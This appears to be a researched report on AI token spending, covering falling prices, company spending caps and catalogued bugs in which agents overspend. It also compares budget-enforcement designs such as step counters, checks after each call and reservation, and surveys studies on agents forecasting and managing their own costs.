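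Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, says in IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* that the company bars frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, from certain tasks that run overnight in a loop, such as preparing a daily news briefing. This can save a lot of money, since an uncached heartbeat costs 80 times as much on Claude Fable 5.2 as on Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Falling prices and slower spending

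Companies tightened these limits while prices were falling. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Kharazian reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid, across different models and types of token, fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. OpenAI halved its API prices for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that month, and Anthropic also made large cuts, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*. Some of the drop in the average comes from customers choosing cheaper models, so it overstates how much any one model's price fell.

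Token use kept rising, but spending on tokens grew only 1.5 percent across August and September, after a 42 percent jump in July. In Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), Ramp's co-chief executive Eric Glyman says that "Jevons paradox broke". The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. AI investors have hoped for a strong version of this effect, in which every price cut increases use enough to raise total spending.

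Later figures are less dramatic than Glyman's phrase. In the week ending October 23, token volume was 37.1 percent higher and spending 8.9 percent higher than in the same week a month earlier (Ramp, 2026), so spending per token had fallen by about 21 percent. For October as a whole, however, Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that AI spending grew only 1.65 percent.

One percent of businesses account for about 80 percent of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the median firm in the top 1 percent spent about $10,200 per employee, while the median firm overall spent $16.32. A policy change at a few large customers could therefore move the whole series. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian attributes the slowdown mainly to price cuts and also mentions more efficient models. Some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper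 models the default for their staff.

Ramp's data also roughly indicate how much business use runs without people. An agent that worked evenly through the week would use 14.3 percent of its tokens on Sunday. Sunday's share of business token use was 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. This was close to Sunday's 6.5 percent share of ordinary card transactions. Ramp (2026) concludes that people still direct and supervise most AI spending.

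Agents could still be doing a substantial amount of unattended work. If people used no tokens on Sundays, agents that run evenly through the week could account for up to 44 percent of the total, but people do work on Sundays, so the real share must be lower. Agents that respond to events would also follow the working week, since customers and colleagues file fewer bug reports on weekends. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, counted about five times as many tokens from agents as from people in August. An agent that a developer starts on Tuesday morning and checks at lunch would count as agent traffic in OpenRouter's data and as weekday use in Ramp's.

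### Arguments for and against caps

The simplest argument for a cap is that it limits how much a mistake can cost. Managers also say it makes people think. John Campbell of the marketing agency Roast, which has capped tokens since March 2026, told Digiday that the limit had stopped some employees from using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software does better. Some overspending is easy to avoid. An engineering director quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* had to raise the company's API budget several times in April 2026 while it used a high-effort setting even for trivial tasks. Bai and colleagues found that a model's most expensive runs weren't reliably more accurate, which also suggests that companies could cut some spending without losing much.

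Glyman calls flat token budgets "a bit of a silly way of doing things". If an employee spends $1,000 on tokens to earn $10,000, the company should want more of that spending, but if another spends $1,000 preparing for weekly meetings to no benefit, a budget that allows it is too generous. The return can be hard to measure, though. Uber's chief operating officer couldn't clearly link spending to useful features, and a company in that position may reasonably set a fixed limit. Glyman's company, Ramp, sells a tool for managing token spending, so it has an interest in how companies control it.

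Token caps have another weakness. Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton points out in IT Brew that a cheaper model may need many more tokens if it has to repeat a task to get it right. A dollar cap handles this better but still doesn't count the time people spend correcting bad work. Caps can also shift spending from metered plans back to flat ones. SemiAnalysis found that some employees stretch their allowances by using a Microsoft 365 Copilot subscription instead.

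According to Digiday, both sides partly assume that AI will never be cheaper than it is now. One side says companies should learn to control spending before prices rise, and the other says they should experiment as much as they can while prices are low. Prices fell during 2026, which weakens both arguments. Mint argued in June that providers were subsidizing use and would eventually have to charge more, and that may still prove true.

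Many companies use something between a hard cap and no cap. At the agency Brainlabs, an employee who reaches a spending tier shows the work to a department head, who can approve the next tier. Domino Data Lab, a software company, gives each employee a token budget based on the value it expects from that person's use and lets employees approve some increases themselves. These methods need someone to explain the work or notice that the budget has run out, but usually nobody is there when an agent runs overnight.

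## How loops overspend and which software caps hold

An agent that runs overnight needs a spending limit that software can enforce while nobody is watching. Many agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, have lacked a reliable one. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed incidents of overspending from 21 projects between 2023 and 2026, each backed by a public GitHub report. Another 47 entries support the pattern but don't describe a user's loss. In 28, a maintainer acknowledged a gap, 14 are requests for a budget feature, and 5 are borderline.

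One user reported losing about $2,150, the largest loss in the catalog. A Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because of a compaction loop. Developers often fixed such bugs within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which they caught the problem before a user had paid for it.

### How agents overspend

Khan sorted the 110 entries into eight types. Retry loops are the largest, with 27. In a retry loop, the agent gets an error and tries again, and each new call resends the history, including the failed attempts. Khan reproduced a case from LangGraph, a widely used framework, in which an agent kept retrying after errors and made eight calls. Together they cost about half a cent, but each attempt would cost far more late in a long job, when the context is large.

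Missing cost records account for 22 entries. A harness can't enforce a cap on spending it doesn't record. Users of another framework, Pydantic AI, filed four reports of missing or wrong usage figures.

Thirteen entries involve a context that grows out of control. The framework Mastra can have a second model observe an agent's work. In runs with many tool calls, a single call to that observer reached 2 million tokens, which would cost $8 at the ordinary input price of Claude Opus 5.5.

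In 12 entries, the framework either has no working budget function or has one that fails in some circumstances. OpenAI's Agents SDK can stop an agent after a set number of turns, but a maintainer discussing how to wind down the work gracefully at that point said, "We don't have anything amazing here right now".

Eleven entries involve sub-agents that draw on one budget at the same time. Each sub-agent checks the balance before the others have recorded their spending, so all of them go ahead. Maintainers in these threads typically recommend a lock, which makes the sub-agents check the balance one at a time. The remaining 25 entries concern settings that a framework silently ignored, as well as storage and images. In one, a single image encoded as text took up about 254,000 tokens.

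The catalog can't show how common overspending is, because Khan picked projects that offered a budget option or had an issue about runaway costs, then searched them for terms such as "infinite loop". The catalog also leaves out closed products such as Cursor. Khan also checked 20 popular agent projects chosen without those search terms and found candidate cases in 12, but only one person classified these cases, basing many of the judgments on an issue's title and first comment.

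The types are also rough. Two people sorted the entries independently, and their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, an ignored setting that should have turned off retries fits two types equally well. The raters agreed much more (0.84) on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request.

### Four kinds of cap

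A step counter is the simplest control. The harness adds one after each pass through the loop and stops the loop at a set number. This requires no prices or token counts, but it doesn't limit spending. The 50-step job from the earlier examples adds 2,000 tokens per step and sends 3.45 million in total. If each step added 10,000 tokens, the job would send 13.25 million and still stay within a 50-step limit. Some frameworks also retry failed calls within a step, and the counter doesn't include those retries.

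A harness can instead add up spending after each call. It multiplies the token counts in the reply by the prices, adds the result to a running total and refuses the next call once the total reaches the cap. By then, the call that exceeded the cap has already been made. Suppose the cap is $2, and the agent has spent $1.90 when it runs a slow test suite. The cache expires while the tests run, and writing the 118,000-token context again costs 59 cents. The harness allows the call because $1.90 is below the cap, and the job ends at $2.49 plus the cost of the output.

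Reservation moves the check ahead of the call. The harness works out the most that the call could cost, and sends it only if that amount fits within what is left. It sets the amount aside while the call runs, then records the real cost and returns the rest to the budget. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives an example with made-up prices, in which an agent has $0.02 to answer a support ticket. The request has 1,200 input tokens, which could cost up to $8 per million, and the reply may have up to 250 output tokens at $20 per million. The controller therefore reserves:

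(1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146

The call costs $0.01, because the reply is shorter than the maximum and much of the input qualifies for lower prices. A second call could again cost $0.0146, and only $0.01 remains, so the controller refuses it.

Finally, the provider can enforce a limit on its own servers. A bug in the harness can't bypass that limit, and it covers every program that uses the account. But providers usually apply these limits to a whole organization or project over a month, so the limit applies the same way to one runaway job as to ten useful ones.

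### When a reservation cap holds

Let B be the budget, cᵢ the true cost of call i, and rᵢ the amount that the harness reserves for it. The cap holds if every reservation is at least the true cost of its call, and the reservations together never exceed the budget:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ B

If the harness returns unused money after a call, rᵢ becomes the recorded cost of that call, which must still be at least what the provider charges.

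The arithmetic is simple, but the conditions are hard to meet. The provider must respect the request's output limit, charge the expected prices and report usage correctly. The harness must not underestimate the input tokens, and it must reserve money for every attempt. OpenAI's example turns off automatic retries in its client library, presumably because a hidden retry could produce a second charge against a single reservation.

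Sub-agents can break the requirement that reservations fit within the budget. Suppose $1 is left and two sub-agents each need a call that costs $0.80. Sub-agent A checks the balance, and sub-agent B checks it before A's call has finished, so both see $1. Each correctly concludes that its own call fits, and together they spend $1.60.

A lock prevents this by making the check and the reservation a single operation. Once A reserves $0.80, B has only $0.20 available and has to wait or stop. The parent agent can also prevent overspending by dividing the money in advance, but with $0.50 each, neither sub-agent can make its $0.80 call.

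*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents and restricts what they can do, handles deeper hierarchies by charging each use to the agent that made it and to every agent above it. A parent therefore can't escape its own limit by creating more sub-agents. The design also distinguishes a reservation, which sets budget aside, from a quick check, which only rejects calls that don't fit the remaining budget. Two sub-agents that relied on the quick check alone could still overspend together, as in the $1.60 example.

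### What the tests found

Khan ran five versions of the shared-budget race 30 times each, with three sub-agents on Claude Haiku 4.5. The amounts below are in units of a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units in the first four versions, and the sub-agents needed to reserve 31 units in all five.

| Version | Budget | Calls allowed per run | Average spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
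| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in advance, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split in advance, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

The last version spent so little because it used a much shorter prompt. Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer each time, so the 30 runs are closer to one demonstration than to 30 independent trials. They show that the race happens, but how often it happens in practice depends on timing and on how close the budget is to the limit.

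The locked version let only one sub-agent work, although the budget could have paid for two. After the first call settled, 37 units remained, enough for another 31-unit reservation. A harness that queued refused calls and retried them later could have used that money.

Khan's own software is a library for Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns a value. The compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or uses it after giving it away. Code with the unlocked race therefore doesn't compile, whereas in Python a developer has to remember to add the lock. For a single agent, Khan found that a four-line Python counter with the same estimate worked as well as the library.

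A separate test compared the different kinds of cap on the LangGraph retry loop, with a cap of $0.0054 and ten runs for most combinations. The figures are average spending as a percentage of the cap:

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step counter, CrewAI (5 iterations) | 80% | 1,395% | No run finished |
| Step counter, LangGraph (limit of 20) | 118% | 881% | 606% |
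| Step counter, AutoGen (4 turns) | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Check after each call, in LangGraph | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Check after each call, in the LiteLLM proxy | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Reservation with a rough estimate, in Python | 70% | 168% | 153% |
| Reservation with a cautious estimate, in Rust | 12% | 0% | 34% |

CrewAI and AutoGen are agent frameworks, and LiteLLM is a program that runs between agents and providers and can track spending. With the same limit of four turns, AutoGen spent 28 times as much on Claude Haiku 4.5 as on GPT-4o mini. A step limit that works for one model may therefore be useless for another. The models in this test are old and the figures would differ today, but the cause is what each control measures, and a turn limit doesn't measure spending.

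Checking after each call let one excess call through, and the size of that call determined the overspending. Reserving budget based on too low an estimate did no better on two of the three models, which suggests that the estimate matters at least as much as the timing of the check. The 0 percent result on Claude Haiku 4.5 occurred because the cap was smaller than the reservation for a single call, so the software refused to start.

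Khan's results at a more useful cap are stronger evidence for reservation. Under a $0.02 cap on Claude Haiku 4.5 spending, Khan's library, a locked Python counter and the rival framework Agent Contracts each allowed one call and blocked the next. In another 160 runs, with varying amounts of randomness in the model's answers, Khan's library never exceeded the cap or wrongly blocked a call.

### The price of a safe estimate

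Software can estimate input tokens without contacting the provider by counting the bytes in the request, since a token usually covers several bytes. For Anthropic's models, Khan doubled that estimate because the provider can add its own text, for example to describe tools. The worst undercount in the tests was a factor of 1.88, so doubling was only just enough.

These cautious reservations tie up more money than the calls use, averaging 6.2 times the real cost, with a median of 2.5 times. Adjusting the estimates from experience lowered the median to 2.1 times. Asking the provider for an exact token count reduced the excess to 10 percent or less but took between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds per call. That would add roughly 45 to 90 seconds to a 50-step job, which hardly matters overnight but could annoy someone waiting for an answer.

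In a trial with the Rust agent framework Rig, Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a cap of $0.05. It completed 22 and refused 18, spending $0.0404. About a fifth of the budget went unused because what remained was too small for the next reservation.

Prompt caching widens the gap between the reserved and actual cost of calls in long jobs. Most of each request will probably be read from the cache at a low price, but this isn't certain in advance. For example, the last call of the team's 50-step job on Opus 5.5 has 118,000 input tokens. If the harness allows replies of up to 4,000 tokens, a safe reservation is 67 cents, with 59 cents for writing the whole context to the cache and 8 cents for output. If the cache hasn't expired and the reply is an average 500 tokens, the call costs about 4 cents.

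The whole job would cost about $1.76, but with a cap of $2 the harness would block step 43, after spending only $1.42. The team would need a cap of about $2.40 to let the job finish, because the cap has to leave room for the largest single call. The provider never charges the unused 64 cents, and other jobs can use them afterwards.

### Hidden reasoning and wrong records

Many current models reason before they answer, and providers charge for reasoning text that the user may never see. Khan puts this text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. On Opus 5.5, a visible answer of 500 tokens costs 1 cent, and the reasoning could add 5 to 50 cents. A harness that estimates output from the length of earlier visible answers would reserve far too little budget.

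OpenAI counts hidden reasoning tokens in the output total, and its sample controller blocks the run if that total exceeds the limit it set. Reserving the full output limit should therefore cover the reasoning on that interface. Khan's claim that a request's output limit doesn't cover these tokens seems too broad. Khan recommends using the provider's reasoning controls first. Developers need to check how each provider defines the limit, and may have to raise it so the model can finish its answer.

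A reservation cap also fails if the recorded cost is too low, because the harness then returns money to the budget that it has already spent. Khan simulated a provider that reported half of the true charges. In that test, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget, and overspending averaged 14 percent across all sessions. When the provider reported a fifth of the charges, every session went over, and average spending was more than double the cap. Such large errors are probably rare, but the Pydantic AI reports show that usage figures do go missing.

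A lost connection has a similar effect, since a request may keep running on the provider's server after the harness stops waiting for it. OpenAI's controller ends the run and keeps the reservation. *Agent libOS* charges the maximum when it can't determine what happened, which would let a job continue if it has money left. The second rule is probably better for an overnight agent, because one network fault late in the team's job would use up $0.67 of the budget instead of ending the work.

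### Detecting repetition

A budget limits the damage from a loop but doesn't detect that the work has stopped making progress. A Cursor user describes such a loop in *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*. Cursor didn't detect the repetition, and the agent read the same lines dozens or hundreds of times, resending the accumulated history each time, until the user stopped it by hand.

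A harness can catch this failure with little overhead by keeping a short record of each tool call, including its arguments and result, and stopping the agent when the same combination recurs several times in a row. The record includes the result because an agent may have good reason to reread a file after editing it. The rule still raises false alarms, for example when an agent checks every minute whether a build has finished, and it misses an agent that changes one word in each failed attempt.

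Some loops need their own stopping rule. In Claude Code, a large file or tool output can refill the context as soon as the harness has compacted it. According to Anthropic, the harness gives up and shows an error after this happens several times in a row, to avoid paying for calls that achieve nothing. Bai and colleagues often saw repeated work in expensive runs, so detecting it better could save money well before a job reaches its cap.

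### What providers enforce

OpenAI's limits have become stricter. According to an older description that a developer quotes in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a project's monthly budget only triggered alerts and did not stop requests. Another developer reports in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* that project limits had been taking effect a few minutes late before the feature disappeared.

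OpenAI now offers hard monthly limits for organizations and individual projects. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a customer has to turn on enforcement for an organization's limit, and an alert alone never stops traffic. Enforcement isn't immediate, so spending can slightly exceed the limit.

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company's three standard customer tiers have monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and customers can set lower limits for the organization or for a workspace, which is a subdivision of the account. A limit on the default workspace may not cover some usage, including Claude Code when a member signs in with a Console account. An agent running in that workspace could therefore spend more than its owner expects, although the organization's limit still applies.

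Companies that route Claude through Anthropic's gateway can cap each developer's spending by day, week or month. According to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, the gateway blocks a developer's next request after they pass the cap, so it checks spending after each call. Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a monthly limit for each workspace. Khan also lists Amazon's cloud service, which can cut off access to its models when spending reaches a threshold.

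The hard limits that OpenAI and Anthropic describe can refuse a request in the middle of a run. Microsoft argues that a monthly cap can't stop a runaway agent because the total is known only after the run has finished, but that isn't true of these limits. Its argument is stronger early in the month, when most of the money is unspent and an agent can use much of it before reaching the cap.

Some teams write their own script that reads the provider's billing data and shuts the agent down. The script can't react faster than the data arrive:

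| Source of data | Delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage and cost data for API customers | Usually within 5 minutes, sometimes longer |
| Anthropic's cost data for Claude Enterprise | Refreshed every 4 hours, may take up to 24 hours, and can change for 30 days |
| OpenAI's Costs API | Daily totals |

The five-minute figure comes from Anthropic's 2025 documentation, and the Enterprise figures come from its support site. These figures are reporting delays, and a provider's own limits may rely on faster internal counts.

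Suppose a bug breaks the cache and the team's agent resends 118,000 tokens every ten seconds. The input alone costs about $3.50 a minute. Usage figures arrive five minutes late, so the agent would spend about $18 before a script received the first ones. It would spend about $5,100 in 24 hours if nothing stopped it. A $500 monthly cap would stop it after roughly two hours and twenty minutes.

Khan found in simulation that comparing the harness's records with the true bill every three calls reduced the harm from underreporting. When the provider reported a fifth of the charges, average overspending fell from 138 percent of the cap to 23 percent. But an agent can easily make three calls in a minute, and none of these data sources updates that quickly. Teams can use billing data to correct their records overnight or to find a persistent error, but they need the harness's own count to stop a job.

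### A set of limits for the team's agent

The team needs several limits because no single one catches every kind of overspending. A cap on each job, for example, doesn't help when a timer keeps starting new jobs. *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* gives a secondhand account of a developer who set Claude to check for code changes every 30 minutes. The loop ran 46 times in 26 hours and, together with another session left open, cost about $6,000. The account has few details, and $6,000 would be an extraordinary price for 46 checks alone, but a daily cap would have limited the loss whichever session caused it.

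For jobs that usually cost $1.76, a reasonable starting point might be:

| Limit | Setting | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Output per call | 4,000 tokens, including any reasoning | Makes the largest cost of a call predictable |
| Repetition | Stop after three identical tool calls with identical results | Ends an obvious loop early |
| Steps per job | 100 | Ends a long job made up of cheap steps |
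| Money per job | $5, reserved before each call | Limits the cost of one bad bug report |
| Money per night | $25, shared by all jobs and sub-agents | Limits repeated triggers and a flood of reports |
| Provider's limit | $400 a month, on a separate workspace | Covers errors in the harness and a stolen credential |

The $5 cap allows a job to cost twice the usual amount, in line with the typical spread Bai and colleagues found. If the harness never compacts the history, the job reaches the cap at about step 93, so the 100-step limit matters mostly for jobs in which compaction keeps each call cheap.

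The nightly $25 limit pays for 13 typical jobs. A fourteenth would stop a few steps before the end, so the harness should start a job only if at least $2.40 remains. On the day of a bad release, most reports would wait until someone raised the limit or until the next night.

All the sub-agents must share one record of the nightly budget. The lock in OpenAI's example works only within a single running program. If the team's sub-agents run as separate programs, the harness needs a small shared database that checks the balance and reserves the money in one operation.

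If every night cost the full $25, the team would reach the provider's $400 limit after 16 nights. The team might prefer that to a $750 bill for 30 nights, but the harness has to detect that it has hit a spending limit. Anthropic reports a customer's own spending limit as an invalid request. It reports its tier cap with the same error type as an ordinary rate limit, but without a suggested waiting time. A harness that treats the tier cap as a brief slowdown would keep retrying until the first day of the next month. It should instead stop the schedule and message the team, since only a person can decide whether to pay for more.

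## Whether agents can forecast and manage their own budgets

A spending cap stops a runaway loop, but it can also stop a useful job that is nearly done. Under the team's $5 cap, the harness ends a job whether the agent is one edit away from a fix or has been rewriting the same function for an hour. To treat these cases differently, the agent or its harness needs to estimate the remaining cost and whether the job will succeed, and it needs a rule for when to continue, stop or ask for more money.

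### Estimating the cost before starting

The simplest way to forecast an agent's token use is to ask the agent. Bai and colleagues let each of their eight models look through the code with its usual tools, but told it to estimate its token use instead of fixing the problem. It had to break the job into stages and forecast input and output tokens separately. Each model made three forecasts for each of the 500 tasks.

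The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the forecasts explained about 15 percent of the variation. Most models predicted input less well than output, and input makes up most of the tokens. All eight models underestimated their use, and their input forecasts stayed low even when actual input reached millions of tokens. Such forecasts might help identify jobs that will probably be expensive, but they are too inaccurate for setting a job's budget.

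Forecasting also uses tokens. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6 percent as much as the task itself, and Sonnet 4.5's about a third as much, while those of the older Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task. Newer models may do better on both counts.

A trial run makes cost forecasts much more accurate. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five tasks from the same benchmark. The experiment used 12 versions of each task description at three levels of thinking effort and repeated each combination 15 times. Smékal's predictor learned from four tasks how cost varies with description and effort, then forecast the cost of the fifth. Without a trial run, its median error was 161 percent. One trial, costing about 11 cents, cut that to 36 percent and raised the correlation for individual runs from 0.08 to 0.72. Ten trials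 reduced the median error only to 25 percent.

The comparison with self-forecasts isn't quite fair, because the trial does the very task whose cost it is meant to predict. The agents solved four of the five tasks at least 98 percent of the time, so for a one-off bug report the trial might already have produced the fix. A trial makes more sense for a job the agent repeats every night, or for deciding whether a higher effort setting is affordable. Even then, a team would have had to multiply the trial's forecast by 1.9 to cover the cost in 90 percent of the tested settings.

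### Updating the estimate during the job

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for a new forecast after every turn. They recorded each agent working without a budget limit. They then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model either to give a range that would contain the remaining cost or to declare the task impossible. This kept the cost of forecasting separate from the cost of the task.

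The study distinguishes an internal budget, mainly the tokens the agent uses in its own work, from an external budget, which covers the resources its actions commit, such as money or storage space. The difference matters for a purchasing agent, whose tokens might cost a few cents while one bad order costs thousands of dollars. Three of the four test environments had internal budgets: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a set of questions requiring web-style searches, and SWE-bench. The fourth, Warehouse, simulated 24 weeks of stock management with limits on money, time and storage.

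On SWE-bench, the true remaining cost of successful runs fell within GPT-5.2 Instant's predicted range 44 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.5 percent for Qwen3 235B. Opus solved the most tasks, 72 percent against 58 percent for GPT-5.2, but its forecasts were right less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also tested. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high.

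Lin and colleagues put the correlation between ability and budget awareness at about 0.35, but they report that number for different pairs of measures in different places. Recalculating from their published results gives a correlation of roughly 0.45 between the share of tasks solved and either kind of forecast, across the 15 combinations that have a success rate. Both correlations are too low for a team to choose a forecaster by its coding score.

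A harness could forecast without the model by extrapolating from spending so far. In Warehouse, this often predicted money about as well as the agents did, although the agents were usually better at predicting storage. For tokens, linear extrapolation gives far too low a figure because each call resends a longer history. The first ten calls of the team's 50-step job send 290,000 input tokens. Multiplying by five gives 1.45 million, but the job sends 3.45 million.

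Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built a forecaster that accounts for this growth. TokenCast runs outside the agent and learns from completed runs, using decision-tree models that need no extra calls to a language model. It describes any stretch of a job with three numbers. The number of calls is n, and g is the number of tokens by which the context grows. The remainder, b, is the stretch's total use minus what n calls would use if each sent only the starting context. When stretch B follows stretch A, the numbers combine like this:

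n = n(A) + n(B)

g = g(A) + g(B)

b = b(A) + b(B) + n(B) × g(A)

The last term counts the tokens added by earlier calls that later calls resend. In the team's job, the first ten calls add 20,000 tokens, and each of the next 40 calls resends them, for a total of 800,000. Counting only input, b is 90,000 for the first ten calls and 1.56 million for the next 40, and adding the 800,000 makes the combined b 2.45 million. The 20,000-token starting context, sent in all 50 calls, adds another 1 million, which gives the correct total of 3.45 million.

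In a live job the later numbers are unknown, so TokenCast predicts them from signs such as the size of the last call, the items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls without progress. It also forecasts the remaining use directly, and another model combines the two. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 repaired a bug. The initial forecast was 195,000 tokens. It rose to 282,000 when an incompatible library stopped the agent from reproducing the bug, then fell to 252,000 after a workaround passed the checks. The job used 243,000 tokens.

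The researchers collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks, using six models and two harnesses. Across 96 comparisons, TokenCast's error was on average 14.5 percent lower than that of the best rival method in each. Its forecasts before a job started were 2.2 percent worse than the best rival's, but its forecasts of remaining token use after completed calls were 27.8 percent better. For GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, those later forecasts were still off by about 80,000 tokens on average, when an average of 286,000 remained.

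A team would need to train the forecaster on its own kind of work. On unfamiliar types of task, TokenCast's error after completed calls was 47 percent higher than the error from asking the model for a forecast. With 20 examples of the new type, it was 15 percent lower. The team's agent could collect that many in two nights. But both harnesses in the study had compaction turned off, so the team's forecaster would also have to learn when a summary is likely to shrink the context. TokenCast also forecasts tokens instead of dollars, so it doesn't account for the discount on cached tokens.

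### Recognizing a job that will fail

Models are slow to recognize that a run is failing. On runs that eventually failed, the five models that Lin and colleagues tested still rated the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Stopping each run at the first "impossible" warning would still have saved between 28 percent (Opus 4.7) and 64 percent (GPT-5.2) of the tokens used in failed runs, but it would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 also had the highest false-alarm rate, at 6.6 percent of checks in runs that later succeeded, compared with 2.2 percent for Opus. The savings were largest on Warehouse and SWE-bench and close to zero on the search questions, where most runs ended too soon for a warning to help.

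These savings don't include the cost of requesting forecasts. If the team's harness asked Opus 5.5 for a forecast after every step, rereading the cached history would add about 70 cents to a 50-step job that normally costs $1.76. Asking every tenth step would add about 8 cents, plus a small charge for output.

Training can improve a model's judgment of whether a job is feasible. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban examples, and its accuracy rose from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. Predicting a range for the remaining cost was harder to learn. After a second stage of training that rewarded good forecasts, the model's ranges contained the true cost only 47 percent of the time. In three tests on a different kind of task, small models scored between 17 and 36 percent of what they had scored on the original task.

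An outside forecaster can also decide when to stop a run. Ouyang and colleagues compared this approach with a plain cap by replaying 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs on SWE-bench tasks under seven token budgets. After each call, the forecaster added the tokens already used to its estimate of those still needed, and stopped the run if the sum exceeded the budget.

At a budget of 234,000 tokens, half the runs reached their recorded end under either method, but TokenCast reduced average use from 191,000 tokens to 141,000 by stopping runs early that the cap would have cut off anyway. Across the seven budgets, it saved an average of 21.3 percent of tokens with the same share of runs completed. The savings ranged from 34.6 percent at the tightest budget to 7.8 percent at the loosest.

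A replay can show when a rule would have stopped a recorded run, but not how the agent would have behaved differently. An agent that knew its budget was running out might have skipped an optional test or handed in a partial fix. A run that reaches its recorded end also hasn't necessarily solved the task. GPT-5.4 solved only 36 to 41 percent of the coding tasks in the study, depending on the harness, so the same completion rate could correspond to different numbers of working fixes.

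### Getting an agent to spend less

Writing a more detailed task description before the agent starts can lower the cost of the run. In Smékal's experiment, the full description had eight sections, including a user story, a list of requirements and concrete examples of correct behavior. Cutting it to a header and the user story raised the average cost by 29.7 percent, with a 90 percent credible interval from 5 to 59 percent. The increase was between 13 and 24 percent on four tasks and 115 percent on the fifth.

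Concrete examples seemed to matter most. Removing them increased the number of model calls by 7 percent, while removing the general requirements or the success criteria had no clear effect. At low effort, the raw output of the failing test was the cheapest description on four of the five tasks, even though it was often longer than the full version. The team can therefore ask people to paste the error output into their bug reports. Repeated runs typically varied by a factor of about 1.34 around their average, and no description made them more consistent.

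Developers can also train a model to work within a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the work used AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. The prompt stated a budget in steps, tokens or calls to the apps, and after every turn the agent saw how much remained.

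Telling an untrained model its budget didn't help much. Even with 36 steps, the larger model completed only 37 percent of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19 percent. Training that rewarded only success helped, but the agents then used about the same amount whatever the budget.

The researchers therefore compared ten rewards that took the budget into account. The five below all give 1 for success and 0 for failure when the agent stays within budget. The last column shows each reward's average shortfall from the best reward at each budget, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget.

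| Treatment of overspending | Reward for a late success | Reward for a late failure | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run at the budget | None possible | None possible | 7.56 |
| Give no reward | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Give a fixed penalty | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Subtract more as overspending grows | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | 14.01 |
| Penalize both how often and how far agents overspend | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 2.92 |

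Stopping runs at the budget during training worked less well than letting them finish without a reward, probably because the agent never learned from what happened after the limit. The fixed penalty generally kept agents within budget most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks, perhaps because they became too cautious. Most comparisons are based on a single training run, so small differences aren't enough to rank the methods.

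Several of the trained agents made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with a budget of ten steps compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with 32. The gains carried over to budgets that the agents hadn't seen in training and, for step budgets, to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

The main limitation for the team is that the token budgets counted only the text the agent generated, not the re-sent history. The team would also normally depend on its provider to train a hosted model this way. Lamb and colleagues say that a strict budget still needs a cutoff, because none of their agents complied every time.

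### Deciding whether to continue

Let p be the chance that the job will succeed, V the value of the result and R the expected remaining cost. The agent should continue only if:

p × V > R

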